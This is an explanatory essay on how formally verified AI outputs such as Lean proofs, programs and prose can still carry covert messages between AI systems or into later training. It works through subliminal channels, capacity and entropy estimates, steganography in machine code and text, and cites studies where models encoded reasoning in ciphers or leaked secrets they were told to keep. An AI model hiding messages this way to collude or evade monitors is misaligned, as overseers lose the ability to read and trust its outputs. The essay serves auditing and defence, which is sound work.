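# Can fully verified outputs still carry hidden messages between AI systems?

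## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

A verified output is work from an AI system, such as a proof or program, that has passed an automatic or trusted check against a specification, which states what the work must satisfy. The verifier is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects the work. Most tasks have many valid alternatives, which are the outputs the verifier would accept for that task. Which one the AI system produces can carry information to another AI system, or into the training of a later one, without making the output less correct.

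A very small proof is enough to show how. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Suppose the task is to prove that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. One file might contain this:

```
variable (p q : Prop)
theorem swap (both : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro both.right both.left
```

Another might contain this:

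```
variable (p q : Prop)
theorem swap (both : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have first : p := both.left
  And.intro both.right first
```

The short proof swaps the two halves in one step, while the longer one gives p a name before using it. Lean accepts both. If the writer and one reader have agreed that the short proof means "yes" and the longer one means "no", that reader gets an answer from the file, while everyone else sees a correct proof of a trivial fact.

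The text of a Lean proof can carry information beyond the truth of the statement it proves, and anyone with the file can read it. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's textbook, explains that the kernel, the small trusted program that checks every proof, treats any two proofs of a statement p as equal, and that proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". *The Lean Language Reference* calls them "completely interchangeable". Both descriptions are accurate, but only about what Lean's logic can do with a proof once it has one.

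The agreement between writer and reader turns the file into a covert channel, a means of communication that the system's designers did not intend. The term goes back to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), contrast it with cryptography, which hides a message's content but not its existence. One of their examples is a love letter in which the first character of each sentence spells out a secret. Information can also leak through a covert channel when nobody is hiding anything.

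A channel's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can carry per output or per second. A free choice between two proofs carries one bit, and a choice among N carries log₂ N. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify which output occurred, so it depends on how often each one occurs. If an honest prover writes the short and the long proof equally often, the entropy is one bit. If it writes the short one nine times in ten, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. A sender who doesn't care about discovery can use the full capacity, but one who wants the mix of proofs to look ordinary is limited to the entropy. Hopper and colleagues use a more cautious measure, minimum entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely output and is about 0.15 bits in the nine-in-ten case.

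### Correctness and selection

A verifier checks whether an output is valid, not why that output was chosen over other valid ones. It accepts every valid alternative, so its verdict cannot depend on which one it receives. Better verifiers don't change this. Fixing a bug in a proof checker stops it from accepting some false proofs, but all the valid proofs are still available to choose from.

The checking of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how thoroughly people can verify correctness. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he made it with Anthropic's model Claude and that no human-readable paper came with it. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement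 is the right one and that the theorem at the end of the code is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. They also certified that the code compiles, that dozens of people got the same exported proof file from it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs 175,187 modules replayed through the Lean kernel with no rejections.

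A different 17 million lines proving the same theorem would have produced the same four results. So the certification, though thorough, provides no evidence about whether this proof carries a hidden message, but that is no reason to suspect that it does.

Large proofs leave room for choice. When Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was already formalising the theorem himself. He reported in the Xena post *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument by Wiles and Taylor, while he had been following a more modern one. Proofs of the same theorem can also vary in length. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a machine-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that ran to about 500,000 lines before pruning reduced it to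 about 200,000. The theorem stayed the same, so the specification did not require the extra lines.

Selection is easy to confuse with a more familiar problem, a specification that fails to capture what people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. He also found that for around 38 of the mathematics papers OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not said that it did). Both are gaps in correctness, as is a checker bug that an AI agent might exploit when it cannot find a real proof. An auditor could close all of these gaps without learning anything about selection. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has yet to see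 an agent try to exploit a checker bug without being asked to, but the worry helped prompt people to build checkers that are themselves proved correct.

### Simmons and the prisoners

Cryptographers met the same difficulty in 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the "prisoners' problem". Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through the warden's trustees. The warden allows the letters as long as he can read everything in them, partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners accept these terms but insist on a way to authenticate each letter so that they can detect forgeries. They also want to use the letters to plan an escape without the warden noticing.

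Schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban needed messages that the host country could read in full, to be sure they contained only the agreed data, but could not fake. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how to cheat in such a scheme. Two secret encryption keys work with the host's decryption key, but the host believes there is only one. Each turns the same message into a different ciphertext that decrypts correctly. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds exactly the expected message and is satisfied. The receiver also decrypts it, then encrypts the message again under each key to see which result matches what arrived. Simmons called this hidden route the subliminal channel.

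It carries one bit, and in this form hidden bits come at the expense of the protection against forgery. Digital signatures offered something roomier. A signature is a number, or a pair of numbers, that proves a message came from the holder of a secret key. The scheme Simmons used, due to Taher ElGamal, goes like this:

1. The signer picks a prime p and a number ω whose powers give every nonzero remainder on division by p. The signer then picks a secret number u and publishes k = ωᵘ mod p.
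2. To sign a message m, the signer draws a fresh random number r that shares no factor with p − 1, and computes x = ωʳ mod p.
3. The signer solves m = ux + ry mod (p − 1) for y, and sends m, x and y.
4. Anyone can verify the signature by checking that kˣ · xʸ = ωᵐ mod p.

The check works because kˣ · xʸ equals ωᵘˣ⁺ʳʸ, and step 3 made that exponent equal to m. The check does not test how r was chosen, and any permitted r gives a valid signature. The signer can therefore replace the random r with a hidden message h, provided h also shares no factor with p − 1. A receiver who knows u can rearrange step 3 to get h = (m − ux) / y mod (p − 1) whenever y can be inverted.

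For example, suppose p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 7, so k = 17, and the open message is 9. The signer sends x = 10 and y = 9 to hide a 3, or x = 20 and y = 9 to hide a 5. Both signatures pass because each makes the left side of the check equal 11, which is also 5⁹ mod 23. A receiver who knows that u is 7 can recover the 3 or the 5 with a short calculation.

In a realistic version, the hidden message can be about as long as the open one. Simmons divides a signed message into three equal parts. One carries the text, one provides the authentication, and the subliminal channel uses the third, which the ordinary scheme wastes. The signer has to trust the receiver, because the receiver needs the signer's secret key, and anyone who holds that key can forge the signer's signature.

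A language model also makes random draws when it writes a proof, and a number called the seed fixes them. The proof can be checked without them, just as the signature can be checked without r. The key carries over less easily, because Simmons's prisoners could agree on their secret in advance, whereas two AI systems would need to get a shared code from somewhere.

### A valid proof with a threat inside it

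Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI safety researcher, applied this line of thought to AI in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). In his thought experiment, a hostile genie, far cleverer than all human scientists together, is kept in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that its owner controls. To get some use out of the genie, the owner would naturally make requests whose answers a machine can check, and the obvious plan is to set the filter to block everything except a correct answer.

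Christiano points out that this plan fails. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be valid and still encode "some terrible threat" that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. His companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, makes the general point that if a problem has several solutions, an AI can influence people by choosing which one to supply. A commenter on the genie post attributed the danger to an answer's "degrees of freedom besides correctness", all of them used against the reader. Christiano proposed extracting the answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, but later added a note that the scheme does not work.

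The argument makes an extreme assumption, that the genie is so capable that almost any text from it is dangerous, and Christiano had a human reader in mind. In 2026, both the threat and the reader look somewhat different. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis now exists, AI had a large part in making it, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, by Torres's account of Alpöge's statement. Few people will read all of it, but AI models may well do so. Sutherland already ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Running a checker doesn't require reading the proof, but the agent was working with the files. For an auditor, the more likely receiver of anything hidden in a verified output is therefore another model.

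### Three cases to keep apart

Suppose one model writes a proof and a second model reads it the same afternoon, as a reviewer, a collaborator or a monitor. If the writer chooses among valid proofs to tell the reader something, it is sending a deliberate message to a current reader. "Deliberate" here means only that the writer chose the output for what the reader would get from it, and does not imply consciousness. Sending a message this way is the prisoners' case, and it requires a receiver that can decode the message.

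A model could also send a deliberate message to a future training run. If it expects its developer to train on the outputs that pass the check, it can choose among valid outputs to try to give the next model a particular tendency. The next model doesn't have to decode anything, because training adjusts its weights to fit the chosen text, and this changes its behaviour. But the sender has to predict how training will respond to its choices, and it probably needs many accepted outputs, whereas a signal between two agents could fit in one.

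A trait can also pass from one model to another without anyone intending to send it. Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, a practice known as distillation. The teacher's habits and preferences can affect which valid outputs it tends to produce, and the student can pick up an unintended trait from those outputs even when they have no visible connection with the trait. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. It is not steganography, because nobody has hidden anything, and looking for a motive or for signs of a plan in the teacher's reasoning would turn up nothing.

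A single batch of proofs could raise all three concerns, but each requires different evidence, so a test that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, formal proofs were too scarce for hidden messages in them to matter much. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathlib, which more than 700 contributors built over several years, has 2.5 million. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. OpenAI's release in October 2026 contained 722 papers, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code.

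AI output also builds on earlier AI output. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Buzzard notes that the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. He adds that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups. AI-written programs raise the same issue, usually with a test suite in place of the proof checker.

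Verifiers are also used to select training data. A common method is to have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that a verifier accepts, and train the next model on those. This is attractive because the verifier keeps wrong answers out, but whatever influenced the choice among right answers still shapes the training data.

Some AI safety proposals rely even more heavily on verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof certificate anyone can audit. The world model is supposed to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification. In principle, that could include a covert channel, but only if someone has written the resulting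 harm into the specification and included the receiver in the world model. If an AI system searches for the certificate, the certificate is also a verified output, one of many that the verifier would have accepted.

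## Listing and counting the free choices

An auditor needs to know how much hidden information an output could carry before asking who could read it. The auditor lists the features of the output that the verifier ignores, then calculates how many bits they could encode. This total is an upper limit on what a sender could hide, and a high limit is not evidence that anyone has sent a hidden message.

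### What each check leaves open

The list depends on the kind of output, and it has to cover whatever travels with the output too.

| Output | What the verifier usually fixes | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The statement, its definitions, the permitted axioms, the validity of each step | Route, lemmas, order, names, comments, length |
| Program | Required behaviour, sometimes a time or memory limit | Algorithm, identifiers, layout, equivalent instructions, running time within the limit |
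| Prose | Meaning, sometimes a format or maximum length | Wording, order, punctuation, invisible characters |
| Anything sent with them | Often nothing | Metadata, tool arguments, timing, whether an output appears at all |

Lean's documentation states exactly what the verifier fixes in a proof. Lean's strictest checking tool, comparator, compares the file a prover submits with a "challenge" file that contains the theorem statement and a placeholder for the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a positive verdict establishes that the statements match exactly, including every definition they use, that all the configured kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. AXLE's *verify proof*, the documentation for an online proof checker, describes much the same division between what the checker fixes and what the prover can choose.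 In its example, the submitted file proves that a + b = b + a for natural numbers by citing a library result. A file that called one of Lean's automatic arithmetic procedures instead would also be a valid proof.

Some details are easy to misclassify as fixed or free. The order of a theorem's hypotheses is part of its statement, so comparator fixes it for the main theorem. But the prover invents the helper lemmas and can put their hypotheses in any order. Comparator also exports the proof to a separate file before checking it. The export drops comments and line breaks but keeps the names and the route the proof takes. A team that publishes the source therefore leaves more room for a message than one that publishes only the export, even if both run the same check on the same proof.

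Prose can carry data that readers can't see on the screen. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists ways to hide data in an AI agent's messages, including characters with no width, varying numbers of spaces, and Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones. In one example, the sentence "Please confirm your password" has a Cyrillic letter in place of every Latin "o". A checker that compares meanings would probably pass it, so an auditor has to look at the underlying bytes. Other methods on the list are visible but unremarkable, such as choosing between two synonyms or between active and passive voice.

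People most often forget the last row of the table. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) treats each agent turn as an envelope that holds a message, metadata, arguments for software tools, timing information and any actions. Even a request with three required fields leaves some freedom if the software accepts the fields in any order or recognises two names for the same tool. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, adds the length of an output and the choice of whether to make a call. Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending. A theorem prover has this option whenever it can report that it found no proof. The verifier then has nothing to check, but an observer still learns whether the prover returned a proof.

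### Data hidden in machine code

Researchers have measured how much hidden data programs can hold. *Hydan* (El-Khalil and Keromytis, 2004) describes a tool that hides a message in a finished program without changing what the program does. Processors often have several instructions with the same effect. On i386 processors, for example, adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50. The tool treats an addition as 0 and a subtraction as 1, and rewrites instructions to match the message. Two such instructions can carry 00, 01, 10 or 11, and the program does the same job in all four versions.

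The instructions are not quite interchangeable. Addition and subtraction can set the processor's status flags differently, and a later instruction might test one of those flags. Hydan therefore reads ahead through the code and leaves the original instruction in place if anything tests an affected flag before another instruction overwrites it. Fewer than 0.2 percent of instructions caused this problem. Hydan also uses only replacements of the same size, so the program doesn't grow.

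Most of the sets of equivalent instructions had two or four members, so each instruction could carry exactly one or two bits. Two sets had seven members, more than the four needed for two bits but fewer than the eight needed for three. Hydan reserves one of the seven to mean "no data here" and uses the other six to carry 2.58 bits, a little less than the 2.81 bits that seven alternatives allow in theory.

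El-Khalil and Keromytis examined programs from five operating systems and found room for about one hidden bit in every 110 bits of code. A 210-kilobyte program with 158 kilobytes of code could carry 11,766 bits, or 1.44 kilobytes. This rate is low compared with images, in which a tool of the time could hide one bit in 17. Reordering functions would raise the rate for programs to about one in 80. The programs had 315 functions on average, which can be arranged in 315! different orders, so the choice of order could carry about 2,165 bits. Also rearranging several internal tables would bring the rate to about one in 36.

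These figures assume that nobody compares the altered program with ordinary ones. Compilers, the tools that produce machine code, strongly favour some instructions over others, so a program full of rare instructions looks odd. El-Khalil and Keromytis estimated that a sender who kept to the usual mix of instructions would need 66 kilobytes of code per hidden bit on OpenBSD and 1.24 kilobytes on Windows XP. On OpenBSD, the program that could carry 11,766 bits would then carry about two.

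### A certificate for programs

Ideally, a developer could prove that a program has no room for a message. In July 2025, Kumar asked a mailing list on guaranteed-safe AI for research problems (*contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar 2025), and Quinn Dougherty replied with a sketch of such a proof. He called the goal "steganography-free semantics". His sketch uses a distinction from programming-language theory between what code computes and how it runs. Under this sketch, two pieces of code have a hidden meaning if they compute the same thing but run differently. The proof would show that they compute the same thing and also match in how many symbols they contain, how many steps they take, and whether they have an unused argument.

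Dougherty worked with the SKI calculus, a programming language with only three operations. I returns its input. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs x, y and z, applies x to z, applies y to z, and then applies the first result to the second. SKK does the same thing as I, because SKK applied to x becomes K x (K x), which becomes x. But SKK has three symbols and takes two steps, while I has one symbol and takes one step, so this pair would not get a certificate.

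SKS also returns its input, since SKS x becomes K x (S x) and then x. Like SKK, it has three symbols and takes two steps, and in both cases K discards an argument. On a natural reading of Dougherty's measurements, SKK and SKS would therefore get a certificate. A sender could still use one for 0 and the other for 1. A fourth measurement might catch this pair, but a reader can use any visible difference between two terms, even one that nobody thought to measure.

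Dougherty called his notes unsatisfying because he had no example of a message, in the everyday sense, that could get through his formal version of a covert channel. He didn't know how tractable the problem was, although he had begun to suspect that weak forms of the guarantee were possible. He also said that the approach would not try to deal with messages in variable names, such as `I_WILL_PAY_YOU_ONE_MEELION_DOLLARS_IF_YOU_COLLUDE_WITH_ME`. This problem can't arise in the SKI calculus, which has no variables, but it does arise in the languages that people and AI systems use to write programs.

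### From alternatives to bits

Suppose a verifier would accept N alternatives, the sender can produce all of them, and the reader can tell them apart. A message of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and each value needs its own output. So 2ᵇ can't be larger than N, and b is at most log₂ N, whatever the encoding. When the sender can make several choices independently, the numbers of alternatives multiply, so the bits add.

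For a sender who has to keep to the usual mix of outputs, the limit is the entropy. If the alternatives normally occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, this is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

This equals log₂ N when all N alternatives are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) applies this limit to language models whose outputs must follow their normal distribution exactly.

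The paper computes the entropy over the visible text, and an auditor should do the same. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different token sequences can spell the same sentence. A reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which sequence produced it.

Hydan's data show how far entropy can fall below log₂ N. In 592 OpenBSD programs, compilers subtracted a small constant with a subtraction instruction 108,266 times and by adding a negative number 509,372 times. A sender can hide one bit in each such instruction by ignoring that mix, but only 0.67 bits while keeping to it. To add a small constant, the compilers used an addition 960,798 times and subtracted a negative number only 174 times, so the entropy of that choice is about 0.0025 bits.

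Entropy also adds up over a series of outputs, as long as the auditor measures each one given those that came before. If the second output repeats the choices made in the first, it adds nothing. Tailor relies on this addition to bound what a whole conversation between agents can leak. The total can be large even when each choice is small. In Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one free choice between two options in every ten lines would give 1.3 million bits, or about 160 kilobytes, enough for the text of a novella.

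Both log₂ N and the entropy are upper limits, and a real sender may fall far short of them. For example, a theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, but the sender may be able to find only one. A model that cannot control its wording precisely could generate K valid outputs and send the one that matches its message, but this conveys at most log₂ K bits, so sending ten bits takes about a thousand valid outputs.

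Software that controls the sampling directly can do much better. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) compares schemes that use a language model's token probabilities to embed a message. Earlier schemes used between 40 and 93 percent of the information available in the text, and the paper's own scheme uses 98 to 99 percent. These schemes require the sender and reader to share a secret key. Researchers can also train a model to hide messages itself. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), they stopped training once readers could fully recover about half of the 32-bit secrets. Since better methods keep getting closer to the ceiling, an auditor is safer using the ceiling than what any particular sender achieves.

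### A worked example

Suppose a helper lemma in a Lean proof has three hypotheses, which can come in any order. Its proof uses four variables, and the prover picks each variable's name from a separate list of 16. The proof can take either of two routes to the result, and every combination of these choices passes the check.

| Choice | Alternatives | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order of three hypotheses | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 2.6 |
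| Four names, 16 options each | 16⁴ = 65,536 | 16 |
| Proof route | 2 | 1 |
| All together | 6 × 65,536 × 2 = 786,432 | 19.6 |

The lemma can carry up to 19.6 bits, enough to spell any four-letter word. Most of those bits come from the variable names, which have no mathematical importance. The route is the only choice a mathematician would find interesting, and it accounts for one bit.

Suppose the developer rewrites every lemma before release, putting the hypotheses in a standard order and giving the variables standard names. Equivalent versions of a lemma then share a single representation, called a canonical form. The only choice left is between the two routes, so each lemma can carry one bit. A thousand such lemmas could then carry 1,000 bits, down from about 19,600.

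The total depends on how the names are chosen and how many variables each route needs. If all four names came from one list of 16 and had to be different, there would be 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways to choose them, and the lemma could carry 19.0 bits in total. If one route needed only three variables, the auditor would have to count each route separately and add the results, giving 393,216 + 24,576 = 417,792 alternatives, or 18.7 bits.

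A free comment would carry more bits than everything else in the example. If the prover can write 100 characters from an alphabet of 64, the comment can carry 600 bits, and if its length is unlimited, so is the number of bits. It therefore makes sense to remove such fields, or limit their length, before counting anything else.

To calculate the entropy, the auditor needs to know how often the prover makes each choice. Suppose it uses the expected order of hypotheses nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. It gives each variable the first name on the list half the time, with the other 15 names equally likely, and it takes the shorter route three times in four. If these choices are independent, the order contributes 0.7 bits, the names 11.8 and the route 0.8. The total is 13.3 bits, compared with 19.6 for a sender that doesn't try to match the prover's usual choices.

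### Estimating a 1,000-token answer

Nobody can list every acceptable way to write a page of prose. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an auditor with access to those probabilities can measure the entropy per token and multiply it by the number of tokens in the answer.

*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* gives measurements for three open models of about 7 billion parameters responding to general instructions. The models sampled from their full vocabulary at a temperature of 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports a related quantity, the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. Its base-2 logarithm is therefore the entropy in bits per token.

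| Measurement | Task | Bits per token | Bits in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Llama 3 | General instructions | 0.62 | 620 |
| Same paper, Mistral | General instructions | 0.82 | 820 |
| Same paper, Qwen2 | General instructions | 1.56 | 1,560 |
| Yang and colleagues, branching factor 1.28 | Science exam questions | 0.36 | 360 |
| Same paper, branching factor 2.17 | Stories, after alignment training | 1.12 | 1,120 |
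| Same paper, branching factor 4.05 | Stories, before alignment training | 2.02 | 2,020 |

For models that have had alignment training, which makes them more helpful and safer, the range is about 360 to 1,560 bits, or one or two sentences of plain text. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens and used a lower temperature for the exam questions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor should measure the system under review rather than use a figure from this table.

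*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the same formula, tokens times entropy per token, but puts the typical entropy for communication between agents at "several bits per token". That looks too high for ordinary answers from aligned models. Yang and colleagues found that alignment training usually reduces the branching factor by a factor of two to five, which removes roughly 1 to 2.3 bits per token. They also found that the branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so an average from short answers may overstate the capacity of a long one.

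Multiplying in this way gives the entropy of everything the model might write, including outputs that the verifier would reject. For verified outputs, the auditor should filter the samples first and then measure the entropy of those that pass, which can be higher. Suppose a prover gives the same wrong proof nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of 1,024 valid proofs at random. The entropy of all its attempts is about 1.5 bits, but the entropy of the accepted proofs is 10 bits, because the verifier has removed the one predictable answer.

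### When nobody can list the alternatives

Large proofs and programs have too many valid alternatives to write down, and the auditor may not have access to the model's probabilities. One way to estimate N is to start from a real output and mark the places where something could change, such as a name, the order of two lemmas or a choice between two library results. Multiplying the number of options at each place gives a provisional total. Some combinations will fail, so the auditor runs the verifier on a random sample of combinations and multiplies the total by the share that pass. This correction is often small in bits. It is about 0.3 bits if 80 percent of combinations pass, and about 10 bits even if only one in a thousand passes. The estimate still leaves out any alternative that nobody thought of, such as a completely different proof.

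Another method is to give the system the same task many times and count how often two outputs match. A thousand outputs form 499,500 pairs. If five of those pairs match, the chance that two random outputs are the same is about one in 100,000, which suggests at least 100,000 alternatives, or 16.6 bits. The true number could be higher because matches become more common when some outputs are likelier than others. The method needs many samples. If all 786,432 versions of the lemma in the worked example were equally likely, a thousand samples would probably contain no matching pair, and the auditor would learn only that N is large.

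If the model's probabilities are available, the auditor can estimate the effective number of outputs without waiting for matches. Yang and colleagues treat the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. The effective number of branches is the branching factor raised to the power of the output's length in tokens. At a branching factor of 1.28, a 1,000-token answer has about 2³⁵⁶ branches. They estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they computed the entropy over all the candidate tokens at each step. For long ones, they used the probability of the whole sampled text, because its negative logarithm per token approaches the average entropy per token as the text grows. They warn that a simple average over sampled tokens comes out too low when samples are limited, because the samples miss rare continuations.

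Even a perfect estimate of the model's entropy can be far below what an adversary could use, because sampling shows only what the system normally does. In an extreme case from Hydan's data, OpenBSD's compilers had at least five interchangeable instructions for setting the status flags according to a register's value, but used the same one, `test`, all 593,610 times. Sampling those programs would give an entropy of zero, yet a sender who varied the instruction could hide up to 2.3 bits in each one. The program would still pass any check of what it computes.

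An adversary may also be able to raise the branching factor. Yang and colleagues sharply raised it by replacing the text a model had written so far with random tokens. Unexpected feedback from the environment also raised it in a small test of agent behaviour, and longer, more detailed prompts sometimes did too. Anyone who can choose the task or the prompt can therefore look for cases that give the model more freedom than the ones the auditor sampled.

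Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how an attacker who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside ordinary replies. To estimate how much a reply could hide, they count the tokens that their verifier would accept at each position, take the base-2 logarithm of each count, and add up the results. The count includes every token that would pass, however unlikely the model is to write it. But they measured this on 500 prompts from real chats, and they note that a motivated attacker might find prompts and settings that allow more choice.

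Their method also needs a verifier that can judge each token separately. A proof checker can't, because whether a line belongs in a valid proof can depend on what comes after it. For proofs and programs, an auditor usually has to report two estimates. The first is log₂ N, with N counted by deliberately varying the output, and it applies to a sender who doesn't mind looking unusual. If the sender does mind, the auditor uses the entropy of sampled outputs instead.

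## Who could read a hidden message, and whether anyone would notice

Even if a proof's free choices have room for a thousand hidden bits, a reader who doesn't know what those choices stand for sees only a proof. The sender needs a receiver who shares a way to interpret the choices.

A secret key, which is a string of random bits that only the two sides hold, would be enough. A person could give two AI systems the same key by putting it in both prompts.

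Two copies of the same model also share their weights, so they may interpret an odd choice of words the same way without agreeing on a code first. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. After they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, other GPT-4.1 models recovered more of the hidden content than GPT-5 models did. Built-in similarities between the GPT-4.1 models might explain the difference, but so might stricter guardrails in GPT-5.

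Repeated contact can also produce a convention, and two sides can coordinate without any contact when one choice is obvious to both. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city and cannot phone each other may both go to the main railway station. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current models learned through repeated contact to pass on a secret that their instructions told them to keep, sometimes starting from associations both models already had. Other models did not, and a receiver without the shared history did little better than guessing.

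### Can a gate read whatever an outsider can read?

Some designs for safe AI put a gate between the AI system and the world. The gate is a simpler, trusted program that blocks any output it cannot confirm is safe. People who favour gates argue that hidden messages pose no special problem for this design, because a hidden message is useful only if someone outside can detect and interpret it, and the gate could then do the same.

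Critics reply that the outsider may have a code or key that the gate lacks. To catch every message, the gate would have to be able to decode every code the AI system might use, and if the AI system and the outsider share a key, the gate would need that key too.

In Simmons's test-ban example, the host country reads everything and still misses a hidden bit, which shows that the critics are right in general. But the argument for gates holds for many simpler codes, and Anwar and colleagues have measured where it fails.

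The *steganographic gap* measures how much more a message helps its receiver than a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the code. Both do the same task with and without the message, and the gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a score that is 0 if the message helps both equally and 1 if it doesn't help the sentinel at all.

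In one experiment, models kept track of a series of coin flips, and some were trained to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this coded reasoning raised the accuracy of the receiver, a trained model, by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that could decode none of the codewords gained only about 4 points, for a score of 0.92. One that could decode "Sun" and "Moon" but not "East" and "West" gained 37 points, for a score of 0.29. When the sentinel was an identical copy of the receiver, the score was about zero.

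Anwar and colleagues also tried a code that anyone could read. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The model was not supposed to mention nationality, so it learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for the Welsh. The original model, without this training, interpreted the tone just as well, and both models predicted the loan decision correctly 88 percent of the time.

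A gate can work out some codes on its own. When sentinels had more time to reason about the coin-flip messages, they recovered the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" more often, and the gap shrank. But more time doesn't help much against a proper cryptographic key, because a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

So the gate can match a receiver that differs from it only in weights, history or cleverness, provided the gate's owner can run the same model and supply the same records, but it cannot match one that holds a secret key. An auditor therefore has to find out what the sender and its likely readers share, including prompts, memories and private channels, as well as read what passes between them.

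### Measuring how unusual the outputs look

An auditor who cannot read a message may still notice that there is one, because hiding messages tends to change how often each kind of output appears. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures this change with relative entropy. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of output x, and Q(x) is its probability when the sender is hiding messages, the relative entropy is

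D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers all possible outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, in which case the auditor might as well guess without looking. Otherwise it is positive, and a larger value makes detection easier.

Take the prover that normally writes the short proof nine times in ten. If it starts using the short proof for "yes" and the long one for "no", and both answers are equally common, it will write each proof half the time. The relative entropy is then

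0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The auditor can learn little from one proof, since an honest prover might have written either a short one or a long one. But in a hundred proofs, an honest prover would write about 90 short ones and the sender about 50. More generally, if the outputs are independent and the auditor accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the lowest achievable chance of missing the sender eventually falls by a factor of about 2ᴰ (1.44 here) with each further output.

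A sender is much harder to detect if it uses only one proof in eight for messages and writes the rest normally. Then 85 percent of its proofs are short, and the relative entropy drops to 0.016 bits. It sends an eighth as much, but the auditor needs about 34 times as many proofs to be equally sure.

Even small changes to an output can reveal that it carries a hidden message. In an example from Cachin, strings of bits ordinarily contain an even number of 1s. A sender hides an encrypted bit in each string by changing at most two of its bits, but always leaves an odd number of 1s. The encryption perfectly protects the message's content, but anyone who counts the 1s can tell that the message is there, and the relative entropy is infinite.

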